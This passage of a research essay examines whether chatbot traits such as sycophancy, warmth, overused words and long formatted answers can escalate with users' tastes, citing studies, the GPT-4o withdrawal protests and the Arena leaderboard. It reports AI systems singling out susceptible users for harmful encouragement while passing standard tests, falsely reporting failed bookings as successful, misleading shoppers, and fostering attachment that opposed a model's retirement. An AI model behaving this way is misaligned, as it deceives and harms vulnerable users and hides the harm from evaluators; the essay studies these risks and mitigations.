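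In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Most responded well to responsible advice. The rest, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, responded well to encouragement. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while continuing to advise everyone else responsibly.

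A small minority of users is enough. Suppose 98% of users are best suited by responsible advice and 2% by encouragement, and a reply earns +1 if it suits the user and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that always gives responsible advice averages 0.96, and one that always encourages averages −0.96. One that gives each group the reply that suits it averages 1. That is only 0.04 more than always giving responsible advice, but the 98% have no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it, because they never receive the harmful replies.

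The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little for the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in a travel-booking task, where the chatbot had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, training on filtered data taught it to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched those of the original model.

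These experiments are relevant to Fisherian runaway because they show how a single model can match its traits to each user's tastes. Tastes and traits can then covary without several competing chatbots or a menu of personalities. But the simulated users' tastes never changed, so the experiments didn't test whether a model's traits shape what users want. The researchers also wrote the susceptible users to reward harm, and nobody knows how many real people would do so.

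Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. In 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that their newspaper had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. This evidence doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to single anyone out, because a chatbot that validated everyone equally would also do the most harm to the people least able to discount its validation.

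### The protests over GPT-4o

The protests over GPT-4o are the closest observed case of a chatbot creating demand for its own traits. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the default model for 451 days, and made GPT-5 the default. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and the protests grew larger.

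*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts in 38 languages from the eight months to March 2026. A language model sorted the posts, and early checks against a human coder showed moderate to good agreement. Of the 22,879 posts that gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent.

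Some of the protest reflects a taste for warmth. Protesters described GPT-4o as warm and its successors as cold, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported the same complaint in Fortune days before the final withdrawal. But much of it reflects a wish to keep the same companion. One user in Lai's sample wrote that a companion called Rui could not exist without GPT-4o, and even a warmer model would not have brought Rui back. In the earlier equations, such users have a peaked taste centred on what they are used to, which makes a trait settle.

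People were also angry about losing a choice. In Lai's sample, 52% of the 31 posts that described the change as forced also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned no strong loss of choice. The 52% is rough because it comes from so few posts. In Wu's larger sample, 29% of posts that gave a reason appealed to users' rights or fair treatment. People may object to losing an option they wouldn't have missed if it had faded gradually, so the protest may overstate how strong their taste for it was.

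The posts came from self-selected users, 381 accounts in Lai's study and 6,270 in Wu's. They can show that some people are strongly attached to one model and what reasons those people give, but not how common the attachment is. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but this figure understates the model's appeal because most people on free accounts no longer had the option.

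The posts also cannot show that GPT-4o caused the attachment. People who already wanted a warm confidant would have used it most, stayed with it longest and protested loudest. Nobody measured the protesters' tastes before they started using the model, so we can't tell whether it changed those tastes.

The protests affected later models. OpenAI wrote that feedback from paying users who missed GPT-4o "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained a revised personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This is the closest any public episode comes to the whole loop, because a trait in one release led some users to ask for more of it than its successor offered, and the company changed later releases in response.

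However, the loop ran only once, and OpenAI does not say whether the feedback entered training or only guided design decisions. GPT-4o was warm, GPT-5 was cooler, and the next models regained some warmth. In a runaway, the later models would have become warmer than GPT-4o, and users would then have wanted still more warmth. Instead, protesters still found the newest models too cold in February 2026, while OpenAI reported that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2.

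Users' attachment can also keep a model in use without changing any of its traits. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. GPT-4o stayed available six months longer than OpenAI had planned, and its remaining users continued to get used to it during that time.

### How the case compares with sycophancy

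One requirement of a runaway is that exposure to a trait strengthens the taste for it, and companionship meets this requirement better than sycophancy does. Kirk and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both found that people became more inclined to turn to AI for company or personal conversation after weeks of use, whereas evidence of a similar effect for flattery is limited. Engagement signals would also pick up this change, since they directly measure how much people want to use the AI.

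Whether it would favour a warmer chatbot depends on how the developer runs the test. Let s be a version's warmth, t the user's taste for warmth, and k the strength of the user's habit of talking to the chatbot. Then

log odds of returning = k + ts

If the habit strengthens equally for everyone, k cancels out when the developer compares two versions, just as rising standards cancel out of side-by-side choices. But in a month-long test like Chai's, each group uses only one version. If the warm version builds a stronger habit, k will be higher in that group, and the developer will attribute the difference to warmth.

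Suppose half of users return to the plain version. If warmth adds 0.1 to the log odds of returning through taste, 52% return to the warm version at first. If a month of use adds another 0.2 through habit, the share rises to 57%. If OpenAI uses return visits to measure the long-term satisfaction it promised to weight more heavily, it will therefore favour habit-forming traits.

This could make chatbots steadily more habit-forming while users' taste for warmth, t, stayed fixed, so it would not yet be Fisherian. In a runaway, exposure to a warm release would raise t, so that an even warmer release would bring back more people. Kirk and colleagues' trial points against this, since the wish for AI companionship peaked at moderate warmth. Companionship is therefore a stronger candidate than sycophancy for amplification, but there is no better evidence that it is a runaway.

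Companies differ in their stated aims. Irvine and colleagues state that engagement is the property to optimise in a social chatbot. Meta's researchers call Love reactions a practical proxy for satisfaction, and list retention and trust among the signals they would like to try next. OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement", and that it pays attention to whether users return, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. People would also return to a habit-forming chatbot, so the return rate alone can't distinguish a useful chatbot from a habit-forming one.

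In 2025, OpenAI tried both to limit users' reliance on ChatGPT and to increase its use. It presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5 and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

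## Words and formatting as a candidate

Flattery and companionship give users something they value, so it is hard to tell how much of their appeal is arbitrary. This is easier to judge for writing style. "Delve into" means little more than "explore", and bullet points may make an answer easier to scan but don't make it more accurate. If raters reward such features anyway, the features are closer to Fisher's ornaments than flattery is, because another word or layout could easily have taken their place.

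### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared versions of a small Llama model from before and after preference training. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The later version used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the earlier version, and "nuanced" 51 times per million, compared with less than once. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the real second halves. The later version had also learned to follow instructions, so preference training may not explain the whole difference.

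To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content, one with many of the words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 usable comparisons.

Training can amplify even a preference this slight. The log odds of 52.4% are about 0.1, so at a training strength of β = 10, a common setting, one round would make the odds of a word-rich abstract about 2.6 times as high, still far short of the 29-fold rise in "underscore". Raters would have to pick the abstract with the word about 58% of the time for taste alone to produce that rise at the same strength. Stronger training or several rounds could make up the difference.

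Raters may favour these words because they skim unfamiliar text and take an impressive word as a sign of quality, much as a hen might take a long tail as a sign of vigour. Nearly all the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed, which suggests that the taste for them came first, as in sensory bias. The raters and the critics may also be different people. Juzek and Ward note that criticism of "delve" has come mainly from the Global North, so ratings from elsewhere might not reflect it.

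### Length, lists and emojis

Length matters much more than vocabulary. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service whose users sometimes compare two answers mid-conversation. Answers 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Longer answers often contain more, so users' preference for them is partly a taste for substance. But Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, found that judges sometimes rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

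In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed one formatting feature at a time from an answer and compared the result with the original. As the judge, GPT-4 preferred the version with bold text about 90% of the time, the one with emojis 87% and the one with a list 76%. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, people also favoured length, bold text and lists, usually less strongly than GPT-4 did, but they did not share its preference for emojis. A developer who relied on GPT-4's judgments could therefore have filled a chatbot's answers with emojis that its users didn't want.

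Very little data is enough to make a reward model prefer lists. Zhang and colleagues trained one on comparisons from which they had removed every list, and it preferred answers with lists 51% of the time, close to chance. When they added comparisons that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

They then trained a chatbot with a biased reward model. Training in several rounds, each on the latest model's answers, increased bold text and lists more than a single round with the same number of prompts. The reward model stayed the same, so this is another case of a trait increasing while the taste for it stays fixed.

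### Taking style out of a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, so a model can rise by writing in a style that voters like. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the site's operators correct for this. The ordinary ranking gives each model a strength, b, chosen to fit the votes as closely as possible:

log odds of A beating B = b_A − b_B

Style control adds a term for each feature of style. For length alone, the equation becomes

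log odds of A beating B = b_A − b_B + γd

where d is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between short answers and almost nothing between long ones. The fit now estimates γ along with the strengths. If a model wins only as often as its long answers would lead one to expect, γ accounts for those wins and the model's own strength falls.

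The new term has the same form as t(s₁ − s₂) in the earlier equation for side-by-side choices, so γ estimates voters' taste. In August 2024 it was 0.249 for length and 0.031 for lists. Between otherwise equal models, one extra unit of length on the rescaled measure raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists raises it only to 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the equation, the figure for lists rose to 0.111, so most of the apparent taste for lists was a taste for the long answers that contain them.

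With style control on, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The leading model stayed first. The correction can go too far, because it also removes credit for answers that are long for a good reason, such as including step-by-step work.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by LMArena (as the site was by then called), added emojis and tone to the equation. The two sets of estimates are the closest available thing to a repeated measurement of taste for particular traits.

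| Feature | γ, August 2024 | γ, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |

In a runaway, the taste for length should have grown, but it barely changed and, if anything, fell. This is only modest evidence against a runaway because eight months is a short time, the voters and models differed, and the added features may have absorbed some of the effect of length.

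### The Llama 4 dispute

The extension to emojis and tone came in the same month as a dispute over Meta's Llama 4. Meta had promoted Maverick, one of the new models, partly on its high Arena ranking, but the version on the Arena was "experimental". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, or fifth with style control. When LMArena tested the standard version, it ranked 32nd.

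LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference", and that LMArena was changing its rules to prevent a repeat (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The experimental version stood 30 places above the standard one, and style control lowered it by only three. Many models had nearly equal scores, so the gap in quality was smaller than the ranks make it look. Voters may still have liked things about the experimental version that counts of tokens and headings don't measure. It dropped when LMArena also controlled for emojis and tone. A cheerful tone won votes, but the emojis themselves apparently didn't, since their γ was slightly below zero. They look like a hitchhiking trait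 that came along with long, cheerful answers.

The episode shows how far a developer can move a model towards voters' tastes in a single step, but those tastes may not have changed.

### Using a word and liking it

The best evidence for the other half of the loop concerns vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often in human speech, where people can't paste in its output. Their 2026 revision covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier identified as unscripted.

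For each word, they predicted how common it would have been without ChatGPT, using a blend of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose combined use had previously matched that word's. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% above its predicted level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. "Delve" rose by only 9% in a general sample of podcasts and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Yakura and colleagues found a similar pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, though speakers often script such talks.

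They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. They then had to choose which of the two words they preferred, and picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

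The first result shows copying, which can happen because a recently heard word comes to mind first. The second is closer to a taste, but it concerns what to call an object a few minutes after hearing the word. For the loop to work through ratings, people would have to score an answer higher because it contained the word, and nobody in the experiment rated answers.

Copying could form a loop without any ratings. If people write "showcase" more often, the text that developers collect to train later models will contain more of it. But a model that only imitated its training text would use the word about as often as people did. The word would keep spreading only if each new model overused it again.

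### When a word gives the machine away

In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million scientific preprints from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" all became more common after ChatGPT's release, then began to decline in April 2024, just after two research papers identified several such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which is also unusually common in ChatGPT's writing, kept rising. Other researchers attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which was not released until May. Geng and Trotta conclude that authors were avoiding the words or editing them out.

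They suggest that "significant" escaped because it is too common to arouse suspicion. Suppose a reader believes that 20% of abstracts come from chatbots. If a rare word appears in 1 in 1,000 human abstracts and 20 in 1,000 chatbot abstracts, seeing it raises the reader's estimate of the chance that a chatbot wrote the abstract from 20% to 83%. If a common word appears in 300 in 1,000 human abstracts and 450 in 1,000 chatbot abstracts, seeing it raises the estimate only to 27%.

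Readers who think less of machine writing will penalise a rare word more heavily as chatbots overuse it more, so the pressure against the trait grows with the trait. This pressure weakens if people copy the word, because the word then appears in more human writing and is weaker evidence that a chatbot wrote the text.

In podcasts, the use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. In the last six months of the data, which ends in April 2026, it was 15% below its predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business ones. If people had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to its old level. The further drop suggests that they were avoiding it. However, Yakura and colleagues also report that later GPT models use "delve" less than people do, so speakers may still have been copying chatbots when they used the word less.

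An author may also delete "delve" for fear of what readers will think, without disliking the word. Juzek and Ward's experiment comes closer to measuring raters' own taste. Abstracts rich in such words won 54.5% of comparisons if they did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% if they did. "Nuanced" may have become conspicuous enough to put people off, but Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data.

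As in chase-away selection, people turn against a trait that once attracted them. But here a larger display doesn't help, because a chatbot that used "delve" even more would be easier to recognise. Instead, the word becomes less common and the chatbot's text becomes harder to recognise. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" and "showcasing" while revising abstracts, these words became less frequent but did not disappear.

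### Which features have lasted

Developers seem to have trained out "delve", the most notorious word. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 favours it far less than the early GPT models did, and they regard this as OpenAI's response to the word's reputation. Less notorious words have lasted longer. In early 2026, "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common in podcasts than predicted.

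Meanwhile, readers have begun objecting to new mannerisms. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is about the rise of antithesis, the habit of setting one idea against its opposite, in papers on language technology. If new mannerisms keep replacing the ones readers learn to spot, AI style could remain recognisable for years through something like a cycle of fashion, without any one feature running away.

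Length is a better candidate for lasting growth because it reveals little about who wrote an answer, so readers have less reason to turn against it. The Arena's operators evidently still think that style affects votes, since the default text ranking used style control in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the operators left style control off the web search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. Estimating γ separately for each year's votes, with the same features each time, would show whether the taste for length is growing.

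## What damps the loop

In the two-equation model, a trait and the taste for it run away when e/h, the lasting rise in taste for each unit of the trait, exceeds the counter-pressure c. A measure can therefore prevent a runaway by lowering e or by raising c or h. If it only lowers the training strength a, it slows the loop without changing where it ends.

A developer can also rely less on users whose tastes have changed. Suppose a fraction f of the reward comes from such users and the rest from a source whose taste stays fixed at s. The trait then changes by

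Δz = a[fy + (1 − f)s − cz]

and the condition for runaway becomes

f × e/h > c

In the earlier runaway example, e/h was 0.75 and c was 0.5, so any f below two thirds prevents a runaway, though the trait may still end up high. If the fixed source has the users' original taste (s = y₀ = 1), the trait settles at 8 when f is a half and at 3.2 when f is a quarter, compared with 2 if nobody's taste had changed.

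### Accuracy rewards and the starting model

Accuracy rewards raise c if answers with more of the trait are more often wrong. In the experiment by Soubki and colleagues, such answers were not more often wrong, and the models ignored users' hints only when the hints were no better than a guess. A developer might therefore write training questions in which users' suggestions are right no more often than a guess. This is a proposal, and it would not help with praise for a poem, because there is no answer key for checking such praise.

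*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes a reward that needs no answer key. It adapts the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring method for surveys. The model writes several answers to the same question and, with each one, predicts what the others will say. Answers that turn out more common than predicted score well. Under the paper's assumptions and with enough answers, an honest answer scores higher on average than one that repeats the user's view, even when a fixed share of the answers is sycophantic. The proof compares only these average scores and does not establish that training would make the model honest.

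A penalty for departing from the starting model also raises c, provided that the starting model stays the same. As Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, a fixed starting model limits the total drift, whereas resetting it every round limits only each step. Suppose a penalty of strength k on each step is the only counter-pressure. Then

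Δz = ay − kΔz, so Δz = ay/(1 + k)

The trait's size no longer limits its growth, so c is zero, and a penalty that could have prevented a runaway now only slows it. With k = 9, each step is a tenth as large as it would be without the penalty, but the trait still grows without limit.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes training runs in which the reward rises steadily while the model moves further from its starting point and does worse on separate tests. It advises developers to keep the original model as the reference, and to strengthen the penalty for moving away from it or stop training earlier. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that if noisy ratings have biased one round's model, using that model as the next round's reference carries the bias forward.

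However, developers have a reason to let models change. Xiong and colleagues raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 77.5% to 83.9% through repeated rounds of training. A penalty that limits flattery can also limit gains like this.

### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only to agreement with false beliefs. In their earlier formula, agreement rises only if m₁, the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, exceeds m₀, the average among correcting ones. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement then stays at its original level if

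e^(−βλ)m₁ = m₀, or λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)

If m₁ is already no larger than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the earlier example, agreeing answers earned 0.5 more reward and β was 1, so λ is 0.5. Agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 41%.

Average rewards don't always determine the penalty. Suppose every correcting answer earns 1, while half the agreeing answers earn 0 and half earn 2. The averages are equal, but training favours the answers that earn 2. The penalty needed to offset this is 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.66 at β = 2.

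Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible while keeping the model from agreeing with false beliefs more than the original model does. It deducts the same amount from every agreeing answer, so the relative probabilities among agreeing answers stay the same, as do those among correcting answers.

This penalty could prevent a runaway in agreement if the developer recalculates λ for every release. A growing taste for agreement would raise m₁, and the penalty would rise with it. This works even if each release starts from the last one, because the rule allows no increase in agreement, whereas a penalty on departures allows a small increase every time. Setting λ only once gives less protection. If λ stays at 0.5 while users' taste raises the reward gap to 0.8, one round of training lifts agreement from 30% to 37%.

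Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that keeps average agreement from rising. They have not trained a model with it. They cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing among sampled answers. It is unclear whether the smaller correction would preserve more of the benefits of preference training.

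The penalty also depends on detecting agreement reliably. Users often imply their beliefs, and a neutral answer can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn the forms of agreement the detector misses, and those could grow from one release to the next. The penalty may also miss excessive praise, since praise need not endorse any false belief.

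### Written standards and current practice

A written standard does not change when users' tastes do. Shapira and colleagues take their results to support supervision based on explicit rules or other models. Such supervision lowers f in the formula above. But if an AI judge applies the standard, the judge may favour the chatbot's own style, and that preference could pass to the next judge.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to flatter users or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in their real interest. The company says that Claude uses the document to help produce training data, including rankings of possible answers, so an AI does part of the judging. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement that same month, it pointed to new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In 2025, it had already promised release tests for sycophancy.

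A release test can stop a trait from growing if the pass mark stays fixed, but small increases can accumulate if each new model only has to be about as good as the last one. User controls don't limit the trait for people who choose the highest setting. Neither document states how much weight users' ratings have in training, so outsiders can't estimate f for either company.

### Whose judgments count

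Rising standards distort thumbs-up clicks but not side-by-side comparisons. Comparisons still do not damp a runaway, because they fully reflect a taste that has grown stronger. Damping depends more on who makes the comparison and what they know at the time.

One proposal is to use raters who have had little exposure to the chatbot, which would lower f directly, but such raters may be hard to find. Chen and colleagues found that even newcomers to Chatbot Arena arrived with higher standards over time, apparently from using other chatbots. If tastes spread the same way, a developer would have to recruit people who rarely use any chatbot, and their needs might differ from those of regular users.

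Giving each user equal weight would counter the influence of heavy users. The most active 1% of Arena's voters cast 22% of the votes on unchanged models, but excluding them lowered the monthly rise in rejections only from 1.71 points to 1.65. Reweighting weakens user sorting but not exposure, because it can't remove a change that most users share. It also can't recover the ratings of people who have left.

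Chen and colleagues tested a correction that does remove a shared change. Among 18 frozen models, meaning models whose versions never changed, rejections rose significantly for 17, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they estimated the drift from votes on other frozen models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month.

A developer could adapt this method to correct for changes in taste. Users would judge the same saved pairs of plain and flattering answers at every release, and the developer would subtract any growth in their preference for flattery before training. If the correction were complete, the loop would break even if users' tastes kept changing. Nobody appears to have tried this. The developer would also have to decide which changes to remove, because some drift may reflect a real change in what users need, as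 Chen and colleagues point out.

### Judging after the outcome

People may rate an answer differently once they know what came of it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and judged the assistant. In one version of the training, it judged immediately after the conversation. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they wanted.

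Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of the two resulting chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, and buyers could return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
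| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One chatbot was misleading people, but this didn't show in the immediate ratings. Its rating fell by more than a point once participants knew the outcome. This is good evidence that later judgments can create counter-pressure that immediate ones don't. The effect on sycophancy in general was much smaller. On a standard test, the sycophancy rate was 68.5% for the original model, 70.0% after training on immediate judgments and 66.7% after training with outcomes.

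The participants learned the outcome in the same session, and a product either meets a requirement or doesn't. Waiting weeks for a judgment about personal advice is still only a proposal, and the user's additional exposure to the chatbot in that time could strengthen the taste the developer is trying to keep out. A developer could avoid this by showing the outcome to someone who hasn't used the chatbot. Neither approach would restrain a trait with no visible bad outcome, such as a cheerful tone.

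### Training with foresight

Foresighted policy optimisation, the method that Gauthier and colleagues propose against alignment collapse, addresses errors in the reward model. It adds a term to the reward for each answer:

adjusted reward = r + γ × (change in r that retraining would cause)

The parameter γ sets the strength of the correction. If the reward model overrates an answer, retraining on people's judgments should lower its score. The extra term lowers the reward in advance, so the chatbot gains less from exploiting the error.

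Calculating the change properly requires knowing people's true preferences, so the practical version estimates the change from the last two versions of the reward model. In the simplest case, if an answer's score fell from 3.0 to 2.6 and γ is 1, its adjusted reward is 2.2.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a single small language model, with one billion parameters, and used another model to simulate human preferences. After 500 rounds, a third model compared the answers with those from standard training on 817 questions. The version with access to the simulated preferences won 63% of the comparisons that were not ties. The practical version won 55%, and almost half of its comparisons were ties. If each tie counts as half a win, its success rate is about 52.5%, a small gain over standard training.

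The method also assumes that people's tastes stay fixed. If users were developing a taste for flattery, accurate retraining would raise the scores of flattering answers. The practical version would treat the rise as a sign that the reward model had underrated those answers and would add a bonus. A method that protects against alignment collapse could therefore speed up a Fisherian runaway. Gauthier and colleagues did not test this case, but the result follows from their formula.

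One simpler safeguard for repeated training is to mix in fixed reference data. With enough of it, the system studied by Wei and colleagues has a single stable equilibrium, even though tastes change.

### Costs that users notice

Some damping comes from users. Habituation can lower e or make it negative, though it did not appear in every trial. A peaked taste makes a runaway much harder, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the taste for sycophancy has a peak. A trait might also harm users enough that they stop liking it.

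In Lande's model, if choosing lowers fitness even slightly, the line of equilibria disappears, and so does choice itself unless something like biased mutation maintains it. For chatbot users, a burden of choosing that weakens taste works like a larger h. If it adds k to h, a runaway requires e/(h + k) to exceed c. In the runaway example, any k above 0.1 prevents one.

If choosing leaves a hen with fewer offspring, her preference becomes rarer in the next generation, whether or not she notices the loss. But harm from flattery weakens a user's taste for it only if the user notices the harm and blames the flattery. Otherwise, the user will go on rating it highly. Suppose the harm would give k = 0.3 if users always made this connection. If they make it only a fifth of the time, k is 0.06, and the runaway continues.

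Users may not reliably notice when a chatbot serves them less well. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers rated the misleading chatbot as highly as the better one until they learned the outcome. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more sycophantic chatbot seemed to reduce people's errors less than the ordinary one did, but it raised their confidence more. People rated it slightly less useful, so they may have partly noticed that it helped them less. General awareness of sycophancy made no detectable difference. The ordinary chatbot affected people's choices about equally whether or not they named sycophancy as a drawback of AI.

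*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' posts about sycophancy. Some users blamed training on human preferences, some suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep them engaged, and others held users responsible. Some had stopped using AI for emotional matters, including one who warned that lonely people begin to accept the flattery.

When such people leave, the developer stops getting their ratings. In the earlier example of user sorting, if a fifth of the users who like flattery less stop rating, the flattering answer's win rate rises from 60% to 62%. Harm can therefore weaken the taste for a trait among people who notice the harm while strengthening the average taste in the data. Counting departures as negative feedback would help, if the developer could tell why people left.

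Delayed harm damps the loop even less. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's encouragement may take a year to regret it, and may then blame the economy rather than the chatbot. By then, developers could have trained several releases on that person's approval.

Contact with people who disagree might reveal the harm sooner, because a friend's objection shows what the chatbot left out. This is also a proposal. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the sycophantic chatbot still found their time with others less satisfying despite ordinary contact. But the researchers did not vary how much friends disagreed, so the trial does not show whether disagreement would help.

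### Competition between providers

Competition could limit a trait by letting users switch to a chatbot that serves them better. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that a user who consults several models may do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, even if no provider shares the user's aims. This requires some weighted average of the providers' aims to come close to what the user wants.

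Suppose a user wants no flattery. If one provider favours flattery and another favours bluntness, their biases can cancel out, but if every provider favours flattery to some degree, no weighted average removes it. All the models in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey supported the user's leaning more than they opposed it. This suggests that the providers' biases might not cancel, though the finding is about the models' answers, not the providers' aims.

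Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence on demand is more encouraging. People asked for AI advice more often on tasks where they later found it more useful and enjoyable, but not on tasks where it pushed them towards their initial leaning. Their preference for GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o also suggests that a company can attract users without making its chatbot more sycophantic.

Cheng and colleagues argue the opposite. Their participants trusted the affirming chatbot more and were more willing to return to it, so companies have little incentive to make chatbots less affirming. Competition would then reward sycophancy, and the extra use would bring in more approving feedback.

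Both arguments can be right if users have a favourite level of sycophancy, because competition then moves AIs toward that level from either side. If the present level is already close to it, as the two studies together suggest, competition now discourages further increases in ordinary decision advice, though it may also discourage reductions.

If exposure raised the favourite level, competition would lead chatbots to rise with it. Competition would also make voluntary counter-pressure harder to maintain, because a company that applied a strict agreement penalty could lose the users who most enjoy agreement to a rival with a weaker one. The company's chatbot would remain less sycophantic, but those users would keep getting used to flattery from the rival's chatbot, and their ratings would help train its next release.
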